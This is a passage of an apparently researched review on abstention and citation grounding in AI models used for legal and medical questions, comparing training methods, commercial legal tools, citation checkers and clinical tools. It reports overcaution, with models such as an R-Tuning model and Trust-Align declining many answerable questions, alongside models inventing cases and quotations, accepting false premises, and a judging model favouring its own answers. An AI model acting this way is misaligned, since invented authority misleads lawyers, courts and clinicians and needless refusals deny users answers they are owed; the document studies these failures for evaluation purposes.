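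Rewarding correct explanations raised their share only from 50% to 55%. Most of the skill came from the worked examples. Without them, reinforcement learning produced a model that declined 65% of unanswerable questions but correctly explained under 9%. A larger model can also do well with prompting alone. Given five examples in its prompt, Qwen2.5 32B declined 66% of the unanswerable questions and explained 60% correctly.

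The penalties work differently from TruthRL's. For an answerable question, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns −1, so a model that doesn't know the answer does better to guess. Liang and colleagues included the penalty for declining because without it the model declined 36% of answerable questions. But in a legal tool, a reward like this could teach the model to guess whenever the documents contain an answer it can't work out.

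### Does the habit carry over to new subjects?

Developers cannot train a model on every subject users will ask about, so it matters whether a model that has learned to decline in one subject will also decline in another. Results vary widely.

The model that Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG did well on three other sets of factual questions. With retrieval, its share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 25% on Natural Questions, from 49% to 15% on HotpotQA and from 73% to 16% on MuSiQue, a difficult set whose questions take several steps to answer. It also made slightly fewer errors and got slightly more right on school mathematics problems. KARL's results on BioASQ are also encouraging, since its training included no specifically biomedical collection.

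Other methods make models decline questions they could answer. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it always gets wrong. In their version, a question qualified if the model failed it in all 256 attempts. After training, the model declined 91% of the mathematics problems, although it could solve 83% of them before.

Trust-Align has a milder form of this problem. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, Llama 3 8B trained with Trust-Align got a Trust-Score of 54.9%, just above GPT-4's 54.7%. But the published scores imply that it declined about 62% of the answerable questions, roughly twice the share on ASQA. Zhao and colleagues got a more extreme result when they tested a Trust-Align model on QASPER. It declined 98% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 10% of the answerable ones. The exact figures may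 be unfair to Trust-Align, because Zhao and colleagues were testing it as a competing method with a prompt they had adapted, but the result is consistent with the one on ExpertQA.

Models fail most clearly on questions about time. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) used TimeQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on the date. One question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. It has no correct answer, but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre. After training on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave exactly correct responses on TimeQA more often than GPT-4o did.

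Zhou and colleagues then tested this model on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Before training, it declined far too often, refusing 1,266 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions but also 1,047 questions that had answers. After training, it almost never declined, refusing only 11 of the unanswerable questions and 4 of the answerable ones. Ordinary supervised training on TimeQA transferred better to SQuAD. It raised a larger Qwen model's correct refusals from 193 to 1,062, but also added 311 unnecessary ones.

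The reward may explain much of the failure. It gave up to 2 points for a right answer, 1 for correctly declining, and nothing for a wrong answer or an unnecessary refusal. Only 12% of the training questions in the easier half of TimeQA were unanswerable, so a model that always answered would lose very little. When Zhou and colleagues raised that share to 50%, the model always declined. Doing so earned an average of half a point per question, more than a small model would earn by answering if most of its answers were wrong. TruthRL deducts a point for each wrong answer, so the incentive to decline depends less on the mix of training questions.

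Abstain-R1 improved by 59 points at declining unanswerable questions on a test drawn largely from the same collections as its first stage of training. On two benchmarks not used in its training, it improved by 10 and 9 points. A law firm or hospital should therefore test a model on its own questions, including answerable ones, before relying on a refusal rate measured elsewhere.

### Checking answers outside the model

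Training changes how often a model makes unsupported claims, but it can't guarantee that any particular answer is supported. The alternative is to have separate software compare each claim with the sources after the model writes an answer. CiteGuard-RAG, from September 2026, does this and blocks or rewrites unsupported answers. An organisation can add such a check to a commercial model it can't retrain, and can make the check stricter without changing the model.

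How much it helps depends on its own error rate. In the tests by Jacovi and colleagues, judging models passed 32% to 56% of ungrounded answers. Suppose that a checker passes 45% of unwarranted answers and wrongly blocks 10% of warranted ones (the second figure is invented). Applied to the ASQA results for Llama 3 8B, it would give roughly these numbers:

| | Warranted answers, out of 610 | Unwarranted answers, out of 338 |
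|---|---|---|
| FRONT, no check | 609 | 330 |
| Trust-Align, no check | 416 | 119 |
| FRONT with the check | 548 | 149 |
| Trust-Align with the check | 374 | 54 |

This mediocre checker lets through 30 more unwarranted answers than training with Trust-Align does, but it keeps 132 more warranted ones. It is therefore the better choice unless an unwarranted answer does more than about four times as much harm as a warranted one does good. When the stakes are higher, combining the two is better, although the table probably overstates the benefit. The unwarranted answers that a trained model still gives are likely to look well supported, so a checker would miss more of them.

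The two approaches also catch different errors. A check can stop a precedent that a model invents despite its training, but it can't recover an answer that an overcautious model never wrote. It would also miss omissions. The response that gave Cooper's sentence and ignored Nelson's would pass because everything in it was supported, whereas a model trained to name missing information might have mentioned Nelson. A check that rewrites answers could create the same problem by deleting an unsupported statement without telling the user.

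Checkers are also weak on details. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, entailment models failed to notice altered dates. Checking before the model answers is no easier. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier to decide whether each TimeQA question was answerable and, if not, to replace the main model's answer with a refusal. The combined system gave exactly correct responses to only 11% of the easier questions, barely more than the main model alone.

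The software around a model can also make it less cautious. Zhao and colleagues tested DeepSeek's chat model with SuRe, a prompting method that has a model summarise the evidence for each candidate answer. The share of unanswerable HotpotQA questions that the model declined to answer fell from 76% to 1%. The researchers attribute this to SuRe's assumption that the retrieved passages always contain an answer. A vendor that uses a similar prompt with a well-trained model could lose nearly all the benefit of the training.

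## How often do legal research tools make claims that their sources do not support?

A law firm usually buys a finished research tool without learning how the vendor trained the model or built the search, so it can judge the tool only by its answers. Magesh and colleagues were in the same position when they tested three commercial tools in spring 2024. They found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, but the comparison between the tools changes a great deal when it includes how often each one withheld an answer.

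### Three commercial tools in 2024

The three tools were Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. Lexis+ and Westlaw search court decisions, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law searches only guides written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

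The researchers registered their 202 queries before the test, so they couldn't choose questions that had already made a tool fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One was a request for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

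Legally trained coders graded every response by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement, including in a passing remark. To test the grading, another coder regraded 48 responses using only the written instructions and agreed with the first grade 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. That is good agreement for legal material, but differences of a few points between tools mean little.

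The shares below are calculated from the published counts. The last column shows the share of answers that contained a hallucination, excluding incomplete responses, which are counted as withheld.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
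| GPT-4, no documents | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ and Ask Practical Law hallucinated on a similar share of queries, but Ask Practical Law kept its rate to 17% by withholding nearly two thirds of its answers. When it did answer, it hallucinated almost as often as GPT-4. If nobody checked the answers, Lexis+ would be better than no answer as long as a hallucination did less than about 3.9 times as much harm as an accurate answer did good. For the other three systems, that limit is between 1.1 and 1.3.

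The last column is approximate, because "incomplete" also covers irrelevant answers and correct answers without citations. A lawyer could still have used some of those. If every incomplete response from Ask Practical Law had been a correct but uncited answer, its error rate would have been 17% instead of 46%. The true figure is between the two, probably closer to 46%, because the tool refused outright to answer the great majority of the false-premise queries.

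GPT-4 had a low share of incomplete responses partly because the researchers told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, although it had no case law to consult. They wanted its answers to be comparable with those of the legal tools, but the instruction discouraged the withholding that the sourcing rule requires. With a different prompt, GPT-4 might have withheld more and hallucinated less.

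### Why withholding more did not make the answers safer

Ask Practical Law seems to have declined to answer mainly when its library had nothing on the subject, and it still got many other questions wrong. It gave incomplete responses to all twenty queries about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, which is unsurprising because it had no court decisions to search.

The tool did much worse on the bar exam questions, where its library usually contained something that looked relevant. It left 5 of the 20 incomplete and hallucinated on 9 of the other 15. One question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The tool retrieved guides to motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on the law of negligence. A lawyer would have identified the legal issue before searching, but the tool evidently searched for the words of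 the question, found plenty of text and wrote an answer from it.

The number of hallucinations also varied by type of question:

| Type of query | Number | Lexis+ | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 16 | 27 | 11 | 34 |
| Depends on place or date | 70 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 34 |
| Simple facts | 30 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| False premise | 22 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

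Access to documents made the biggest difference on simple facts. GPT-4 invented or mistook 17 of the 30, while Lexis+ got only one wrong but gave 14 incomplete responses. A database didn't help on queries with false premises, where GPT-4 hallucinated on only two. But there were few of these queries, and the coders counted a response as correct if it said that no relevant authority could be found.

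Magesh and colleagues also compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool listed to find the causes. Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Westlaw more often found useful documents and then misread them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, compared with 28% for Lexis+.

Some of these misreadings got the law backwards, even though the cases cited were real. Westlaw claimed that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, and cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite. In another answer, it described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing a decision of the US Supreme Court, which a state court cannot do on a question of federal law. Lexis+ described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it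 were in force, and cited the decision that struck it down.

Westlaw also made some claims that relied on overruled decisions without citing them. The researchers suspect that it added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that its database marked as bad law. If so, it left out the citations that could have alerted readers to the problem but kept the false claims. The sourcing rule would require it to delete those claims too.

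### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw "to nearly zero". The two companies used "hallucination" in different ways. The LexisNexis promise holds only if it means that each link leads to a real document, whether or not it supports the claim. When LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI after the test, it said "our promise is not perfection" but repeated its promise about linked citations.

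Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. It granted access after the researchers released their first results, so they tested the tool in late May 2024, about a month after the other tools.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard queries, and they don't present their rates as estimates for everyday legal work. Only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. The products and their underlying models have also changed since 2024, so these figures are not a sound basis for choosing between current versions. They do refute the claim that retrieval had solved the problem by 2024.

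### Longer answers have more room for errors

Westlaw's answers also had more room for error because they averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ and 175 for Ask Practical Law. If Lexis+ had kept the same error rate per word but written 350-word answers, about 31% of them would have contained a hallucination, up from 21%. Length would therefore explain a little under half of the gap between Lexis+ and Westlaw. It doesn't explain the error rate of Ask Practical Law, which was the highest of the three even though its answers were the shortest.

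Counting claims gives a more exact measure. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined eight systems they had built by pairing each of two search methods with each of four models. BM25 searches for the words in the question, while E5 compares embeddings. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Software then split each answer into claims and checked each one for support.

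GPT-5 with keyword search performed best overall. It made at least one unsupported claim in 20.1% of its answers on the GDPR, tied with two other systems, and in 8.3% of its answers on the civil code. The worst systems, which used the small model Llama 3.1 8B, did so in nearly half of their answers.

If a share *q* of claims is unsupported and an answer contains *m* claims, the chance that the answer contains at least one unsupported claim is

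1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*,

provided that errors are independent of each other. For GPT-5 with keyword search, *q* was 1.5% on the GDPR and *m* averaged about 18, which gives 24%. The table compares this kind of prediction with the actual rates.

| System and law | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Predicted share of answers affected | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keyword search, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20% |
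| GPT-4, keyword search, GDPR | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-4, embedding search, GDPR | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5, keyword search, civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, keyword search, civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 70% | 46% |

GPT-5 with keyword search and GPT-4 with embedding search made unsupported claims at the same rate per answer on the GDPR. GPT-4's claims were twice as likely to be unsupported, but its answers were less than half as long. A lawyer who wants a short answer and one who wants a thorough memo could reasonably prefer different systems.

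The predictions are close for the GPT systems, so their errors seem to be scattered almost at random, while Llama's are more concentrated in certain answers. Scattered errors are harder to catch, because 17 sound claims in an answer give the reader no reason to doubt the eighteenth. They are also a reason to apply the sourcing rule to individual claims rather than to whole answers. A perfect checker that deleted only the unsupported claims would remove about 1.5% of what GPT-5 wrote on the GDPR, while one that blocked every answer containing an unsupported claim would remove a fifth of the answers.

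### What the software can and cannot detect

Das and colleagues also give "strict" rates, which are meant to count only the claims that the evidence contradicts. A strict rate should never be higher than the ordinary one, but the strict rate for the share of answers affected is higher in 5 of the 16 pairings of system and law. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary 8.3%.

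A companion paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), helps explain this. The ordinary rates for claims match its figures for claims that neither the reference answer nor the retrieved text supports. A claim that contradicts the reference answer can therefore pass the ordinary test if a retrieved passage supports it, yet still count as a contradiction. The software is also very bad at recognising contradictions. A legal expert labelled 453 claims about the GDPR, 7 of them as contradictions. The software found only one of the 7 and wrongly flagged 37 others. The strict rates are therefore best ignored, as is the August study's conclusion, based on them, that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 at avoiding the most serious errors.

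The ordinary rates are rough too, since the software agreed with the expert on only about 72% of the same GDPR claims. The test also uses a looser meaning of "grounded" than Magesh and colleagues do, because it counts a claim as grounded if the retrieved text supports it. Comparing the 8.3% with their 17% therefore does not show that legal tools had become twice as reliable.

The companion paper also shows that the sourcing rule would remove fewer correct claims when the search is better. With embedding search, the passages that GPT-5 received on the GDPR supported only 65% of the claims in the reference answers, and GPT-5 filled some of the gaps from memory. About 8.6% of its claims agreed with the reference answer but had no support in the passages, and another 5.6% had support from neither. The sourcing rule would remove both groups. That is worthwhile only if a claim in the second group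 does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a correct claim does good, and some claims in the second group may also have been true. With keyword search, the passages supported 86% of the reference claims, and the two groups shrank to 1.6% and 1.5%.

Das and colleagues suggest that keyword search did well because it suits the fixed vocabulary of legal texts. But GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's questions from those same texts, which may have made the right passages unusually easy to find by keyword.

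A second set of questions supports that suspicion. A legal expert who had no part in the benchmark wrote 142 new questions, half on each law. On these, GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims in 22.5% of its answers on the GDPR and 33.8% on the civil code, four times its earlier rate. GPT-4 with embedding search did so in 4.2% and 8.5%. Das and colleagues say that the main trends held up. Llama did remain the weakest model, but the system that had looked best on the first set did not stay the best, so a firm that had picked a product from those results would have chosen badly.

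Many of the expert's questions contained false premises. One GDPR question in the original benchmark asked how the law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the law has no such requirement. Many systems accepted such premises and built on them. On the expert's false-premise questions about the GDPR, GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims in 31% of its answers, and GPT-4 with embedding search did so in 12%. Training a model to decline when its documents lack an answer may not fix this, because the documents usually contain related material and the model has to detect that the premise is false.

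### Newer products against lawyers

None of these studies compares the tools with people. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a comparison of three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers doing research by hand. All of them answered the same 210 questions, and law firms and academics graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported these scores for accuracy:

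| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
| Lawyers | 71% |

The lawyers' score shows that people doing legal research also make mistakes. Lawyers still did better than the AI products on about a third of the question types, especially those that called for close interpretation, such as distinguishing between similar precedents. All the AI products struggled with questions that covered several states, where their scores fell by an average of 11 points.

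ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised legal tools, but it scored lower for citing reliable and relevant authorities, with 70% compared to their average of 76%. Vals attributes the difference to the tools' own legal databases. A database may therefore do more to help a lawyer verify an answer than to make the answer correct.

In some cases the legal tools reported that they couldn't find the right documents and explained why the available sources weren't enough. The sourcing rule calls for this behaviour, but the press account doesn't state how often it happened.

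The study also lacks three large vendors, because participation was voluntary. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex agreed to join but withdrew before publication, saying that the test did not suit products for large organisations. Vendors that expect to do badly have a reason to stay away, so the scores may overstate how well legal tools perform as a group. The scores also predate the current generation of models.

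### When there is no database

When a legal tool's search finds nothing, the tool has to decline to answer or fall back on the model's memory. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested 21 models without search. They wrote questions about the issues in 1,000 American court opinions and asked the models for the cases that each court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. SaulLM-54B, a model with special training in law, scored about 4.

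For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring responses still named at least one specific case or citation. Chen and colleagues call this the "misleading answer rate", which is a little harsh because their reference list includes only the cases the court cited, so a response that named a different but relevant precedent would also count as misleading. They also told the models in the main prompt to act as legal experts and list the citations directly, which left little room to express doubt.

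The researchers then added an instruction telling three small open models not to guess if they were uncertain about a citation, but to say that they couldn't verify it.

| Model | Misleading answers before | Misleading answers after | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

The models gave almost no correct citations with or without the instruction, which can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. Because declining would have lost very few right answers, the models should have declined nearly every question for any positive value of *L*. Even the model that responded most to the instruction gave misleading answers to more than six in ten questions. Developers therefore take a considerable risk if they rely on a sentence in the prompt to enforce the sourcing rule, at least with small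 models like these.

The models seemed much better at judging citations than at recalling them. When asked whether a named case was the right authority, and to correct it if not, they scored between 67 and 96. However, Mistral 7B scored highest, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 points. These results make it doubtful that the test measured legal knowledge. A small model could perhaps do well by answering in a way that the scoring happened to reward.

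Newer models don't necessarily invent fewer cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive versions of ChatGPT's default model and checked the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or attached to the wrong case name. The share fell to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These are minimum figures for faulty citations, because they don't count real cases that failed to support the argument.

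The error rate may have risen partly because newer models cite more cases per document, including more obscure ones. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases, which are easy to recall. Citing more cases may produce better arguments, but it also makes checking harder and gives each document more chances to contain an error. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invented or mismatched case at the 2024 rate, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate.

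### Can software check the citations?

Liu and colleagues at Princeton also tested whether AI could catch such errors before a document reached a court. They took excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted five kinds of mistake in half of them: invented citations, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misdescribed rulings. They added 300 statements, written by language models, about what a case had decided. Most of these statements were wrong.

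AI agents then searched legal databases and the web and flagged whatever they thought was wrong. Recall is the share of errors that the agents flagged, and precision is the share of their flags that were right.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without search | 58% | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5, as an agent | 84% | 41% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, as an agent | 63% | 76% | 69% |

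GPT-5 found more of the errors than Claude did, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude's flags were far more reliable, but it missed more than a third of the errors. A lawyer about to file a brief might accept many false alarms to catch more errors, but a judge wouldn't want to rely on GPT-5's flags to accuse someone of inventing a case.

Precision would probably be lower in practice, because so many of the test's citations (about a quarter) were bad. If only 7% were bad and the systems behaved the same way, roughly one in seven of GPT-5's flags and four in ten of Claude's would be right.

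Many false alarms came from gaps in the sources. The agents relied heavily on CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, which lacked 132 of the genuine citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as errors, treating a missing document as proof that the case didn't exist. GPT-5 flagged only 25%. It confirmed 40 through other sources and left 33 undecided, so checkers sometimes need to abstain too.

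Missing page numbers also caused problems. Page numbers are often available only through Westlaw or LexisNexis, and nearly 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. GPT-5 found 53% of the wrong page references, compared with 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misdescribed rulings.

If a tool may state only what it can source, people who rely on free collections will get fewer answers than people who can pay for a commercial database. This gap is avoidable. Canada's free national collection, CanLII, has generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search there. In the United States, people who represent themselves in court are among the most likely to depend on a chatbot and the least likely to have a way to check its answers.

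The agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs years before, so an imperfect checker can still be worth running.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases that involve AI hallucinations. Liu and colleagues combined it with their own research and counted more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations by mid-2026, with the number growing each year. The count includes only filings that someone noticed, and it can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI. It could be growing because more people use AI, because opponents and judges have learned to look for mistakes, or because the tools are getting worse. It also mixes general chatbots with legal products, so it can't show whether specialised tools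 are safer.

Using a specialised tool doesn't rule out the problem, though. In *United States v. Farris*, which came before the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in April 2026, briefs drafted with Westlaw CoCounsel contained invented quotations. Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, had said in 2023 that the product "does not make up facts". It also promoted controls that it said required CoCounsel to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all", which is roughly the sourcing rule.

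Invented quotations are among the easiest errors to prevent. GopherCite's constrained decoding ruled them out in 2022. A simpler program could search the cited opinion for the quoted words and, if they were missing, delete the quotation or warn the user. Lawyers can run the same search themselves, and their professional duties require them to check what they file. Mistakes like the one Westlaw made with *Robers* are much harder to check for automatically. The case was real, but the tool reported the opposite of what the court had decided.

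## Do medical models cite real support, and do they decline when facts are missing?

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that doctors in the United States ask OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, more than a million questions a day. Such a tool can cite a study that doesn't support its advice, or offer a diagnosis when the doctor's description leaves out the fact that would settle it. Better citations would not prevent the second error, because no published source contains the missing facts about a particular patient.

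### Real links and partial support

SourceCheckup (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) used a language model to judge whether the web pages that chatbots cite support their medical statements. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SourceCheckup found half or more of the responses lacked full support. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, this was also a problem for models that retrieved documents before answering. One unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail, so the error rate per statement could still be low, as it was for some of the legal systems.

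Some citations contain errors in the reference itself, apart from whether the source supports the claim. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, graders checked the references that ChatGPT-5 gave for orthopaedic guidelines against PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Only 49% were correct in every detail. Small typing errors counted as failures, so some of the other references may still have pointed to real papers.

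Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter kind of citation, in which the model quotes its source word for word, as GopherCite did. They gave 14 models 222 questions that GPT-4o mini had written from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. All the models received the same guideline sections for each question. Software checked that each claim had a genuine quotation, and a judging model decided whether the quotation supported every detail. The judging model then searched the sections again for details the quotations had left out.

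| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Fully supported by quotations | Fully supported after another search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The larger models quoted accurately, but often too little to support the whole claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week. Its quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the twelfth week, which a doctor would want to check. The small models did worse, partly because they ignored the citation format. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, tended to put its citations at the end of the answer.

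A program that enforced the sourcing rule by deleting every claim its quotations didn't fully support would remove 63% of Claude Opus 5's claims. But about three quarters of those claims had full support in the sections the model had read, so the program should search those sections again before deleting anything. Most models also improved when Zhang and colleagues gave them clearer instructions that quotations had to support every point.

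The judging model seems reliable enough, because on 70 claims it agreed with two of the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. But the test was easy in one respect, because the researchers drew every question from the guidelines. Support was weaker on the unsolved research questions in *OpenBioRQ*, where 41% of the real papers that DeepSeek-V4 cited fully supported the claim and another 46% partly supported it.

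### How much may a model infer?

Doctors sometimes accept that a source supports a claim even if it doesn't state the claim outright. For *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians judged 300 cited claims from two versions of a medical model. One version was trained only to answer correctly, and the other was also trained to keep to its evidence. The physicians found no support for 29.9% of claims from the first version and 5.2% from the second. The sample deliberately included many suspect claims, so these are not ordinary error rates, but the gap suggests that the extra training helped.

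The physicians were more lenient than GPT-5.5 when judging the same claims. They accepted 82% of one-step inferences, compared with 68% for GPT-5.5. In one such inference, the source advised against a drug for patients whose kidney function score was below 30, and the model being judged concluded that a patient with a score of 72 needed no change of dose. Strictly, the source gives no dose for a patient with a score of 72. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* has a separate category, "extrapolatory", for claims that go beyond their source.

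To be useful in a clinic, a sourcing rule has to allow some inferences, because guidelines don't mention individual patients. A model could quote the guideline's limit of 30 and label its conclusion about the patient as an inference, so that the doctor could check the two separately.

### Do clinical search tools do better?

Studies of the tools doctors use mostly measure which answers doctors prefer. Feng and colleagues took 620 real questions from OpenEvidence and had 149 doctors compare its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without telling them which was which. The share of comparisons OpenEvidence won exceeded the share it lost by 25 percentage points on accuracy and 39 points on the quality of its sources.

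These preferences are weak evidence about whether the citations support the claims. Two thirds of the doctors saw the answers without their citations but still rated the sources and how easy the answers were to verify. The median time per comparison was about two minutes, too short to read many papers. Doctors who compared the same two answers agreed only slightly more often than chance on which was easier to verify. Doctors also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, although longer answers have more room for unsupported claims.

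None of the researchers had ties to OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the doctors who took part. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Vishwanath and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. General models beat specialised tools in their study, though it had only 12 graders, all from one institution. The study's questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT service, so in both studies the questions came from users of the kind of tool that won. When Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark, OpenEvidence's margin on accuracy fell to 14 points.

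To find out how many of a tool's claims lack support, a hospital would have to check each one, as Zhang and colleagues did. It should also test any model it uses as a judge. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare answers that doctors also ranked, it favoured its own so strongly that its rankings had a slight negative correlation with the doctors'.

### Weak evidence and old guidelines

A source can support a claim and still be a poor reason to act on it. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* examined updates that GPT and Gemini models drafted for a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers. Both models often called modest benefits "practice-changing", and Gemini tended to present early trial results as standard care. GPT also invented 12 studies and took the wrong data from studies 15 times. A program that checks whether references exist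 would catch the invented studies, but not the exaggerated benefits.

Zhang and colleagues separately counted claims that overstated their source, even if only by changing "should" to "must". Among claims that the quotations did not fully support, overstatement was the problem in about a tenth of Claude Opus 5's and a fifth of Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

Guidelines also go out of date. The collection that Zhang and colleagues used combines a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease with newer ones from 2025 and 2026. If a newer guideline had changed a recommendation, a model could quote the old recommendation word for word and the claim would still count as fully supported. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* tells readers to check recommendations against the issuing organisation's current publication. It also warns that sources may agree because they share the same evidence,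 so five citations might all rest on one trial.

Recommendations can differ between countries too. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate, but the results matched management guidelines better for searches from the United States. When two guidelines conflict, both recommendations have a source, so the sourcing rule doesn't determine which one to give. The model could name the organisation behind each and ask where the patient is being treated.

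### Removing the key fact

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain when a case lacks a crucial fact. Its benchmark, MedAbstain, uses about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. GPT-4.1 mini listed the key facts in each question, chose the one whose absence would most obscure the answer, and rewrote the question without it. The researchers gave models the original and altered questions, with and without an extra option to abstain.

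The tests covered open models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families and several of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. The table shows results for AMBOSS questions with an option to abstain. For these results, the models answered directly and saw no worked examples.

| Model | Complete: right | Complete: declined | Fact removed: right | Fact removed: wrong | Fact removed: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
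| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 0% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 1% | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 8% | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 37% | 25% | 30% | 45% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o never declined an AMBOSS question, even after worked examples in which declining was sometimes the right choice. GPT-4.1 answered 60% of the altered questions correctly, so answering them is better than declining only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Qwen2.5 7B often declined the altered questions, but it declined complete questions nearly as often. MedGemma 4B, a small model built for medicine, declined fewer than 1% of the altered questions.

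The instructions may explain part of this. They stated that only one option was correct and asked the models to make their "best effort" to select it, which sounds like an exam where a blank answer earns nothing. A hospital could instruct models differently, but the legal tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that a sentence in the prompt doesn't reliably make small models decline.

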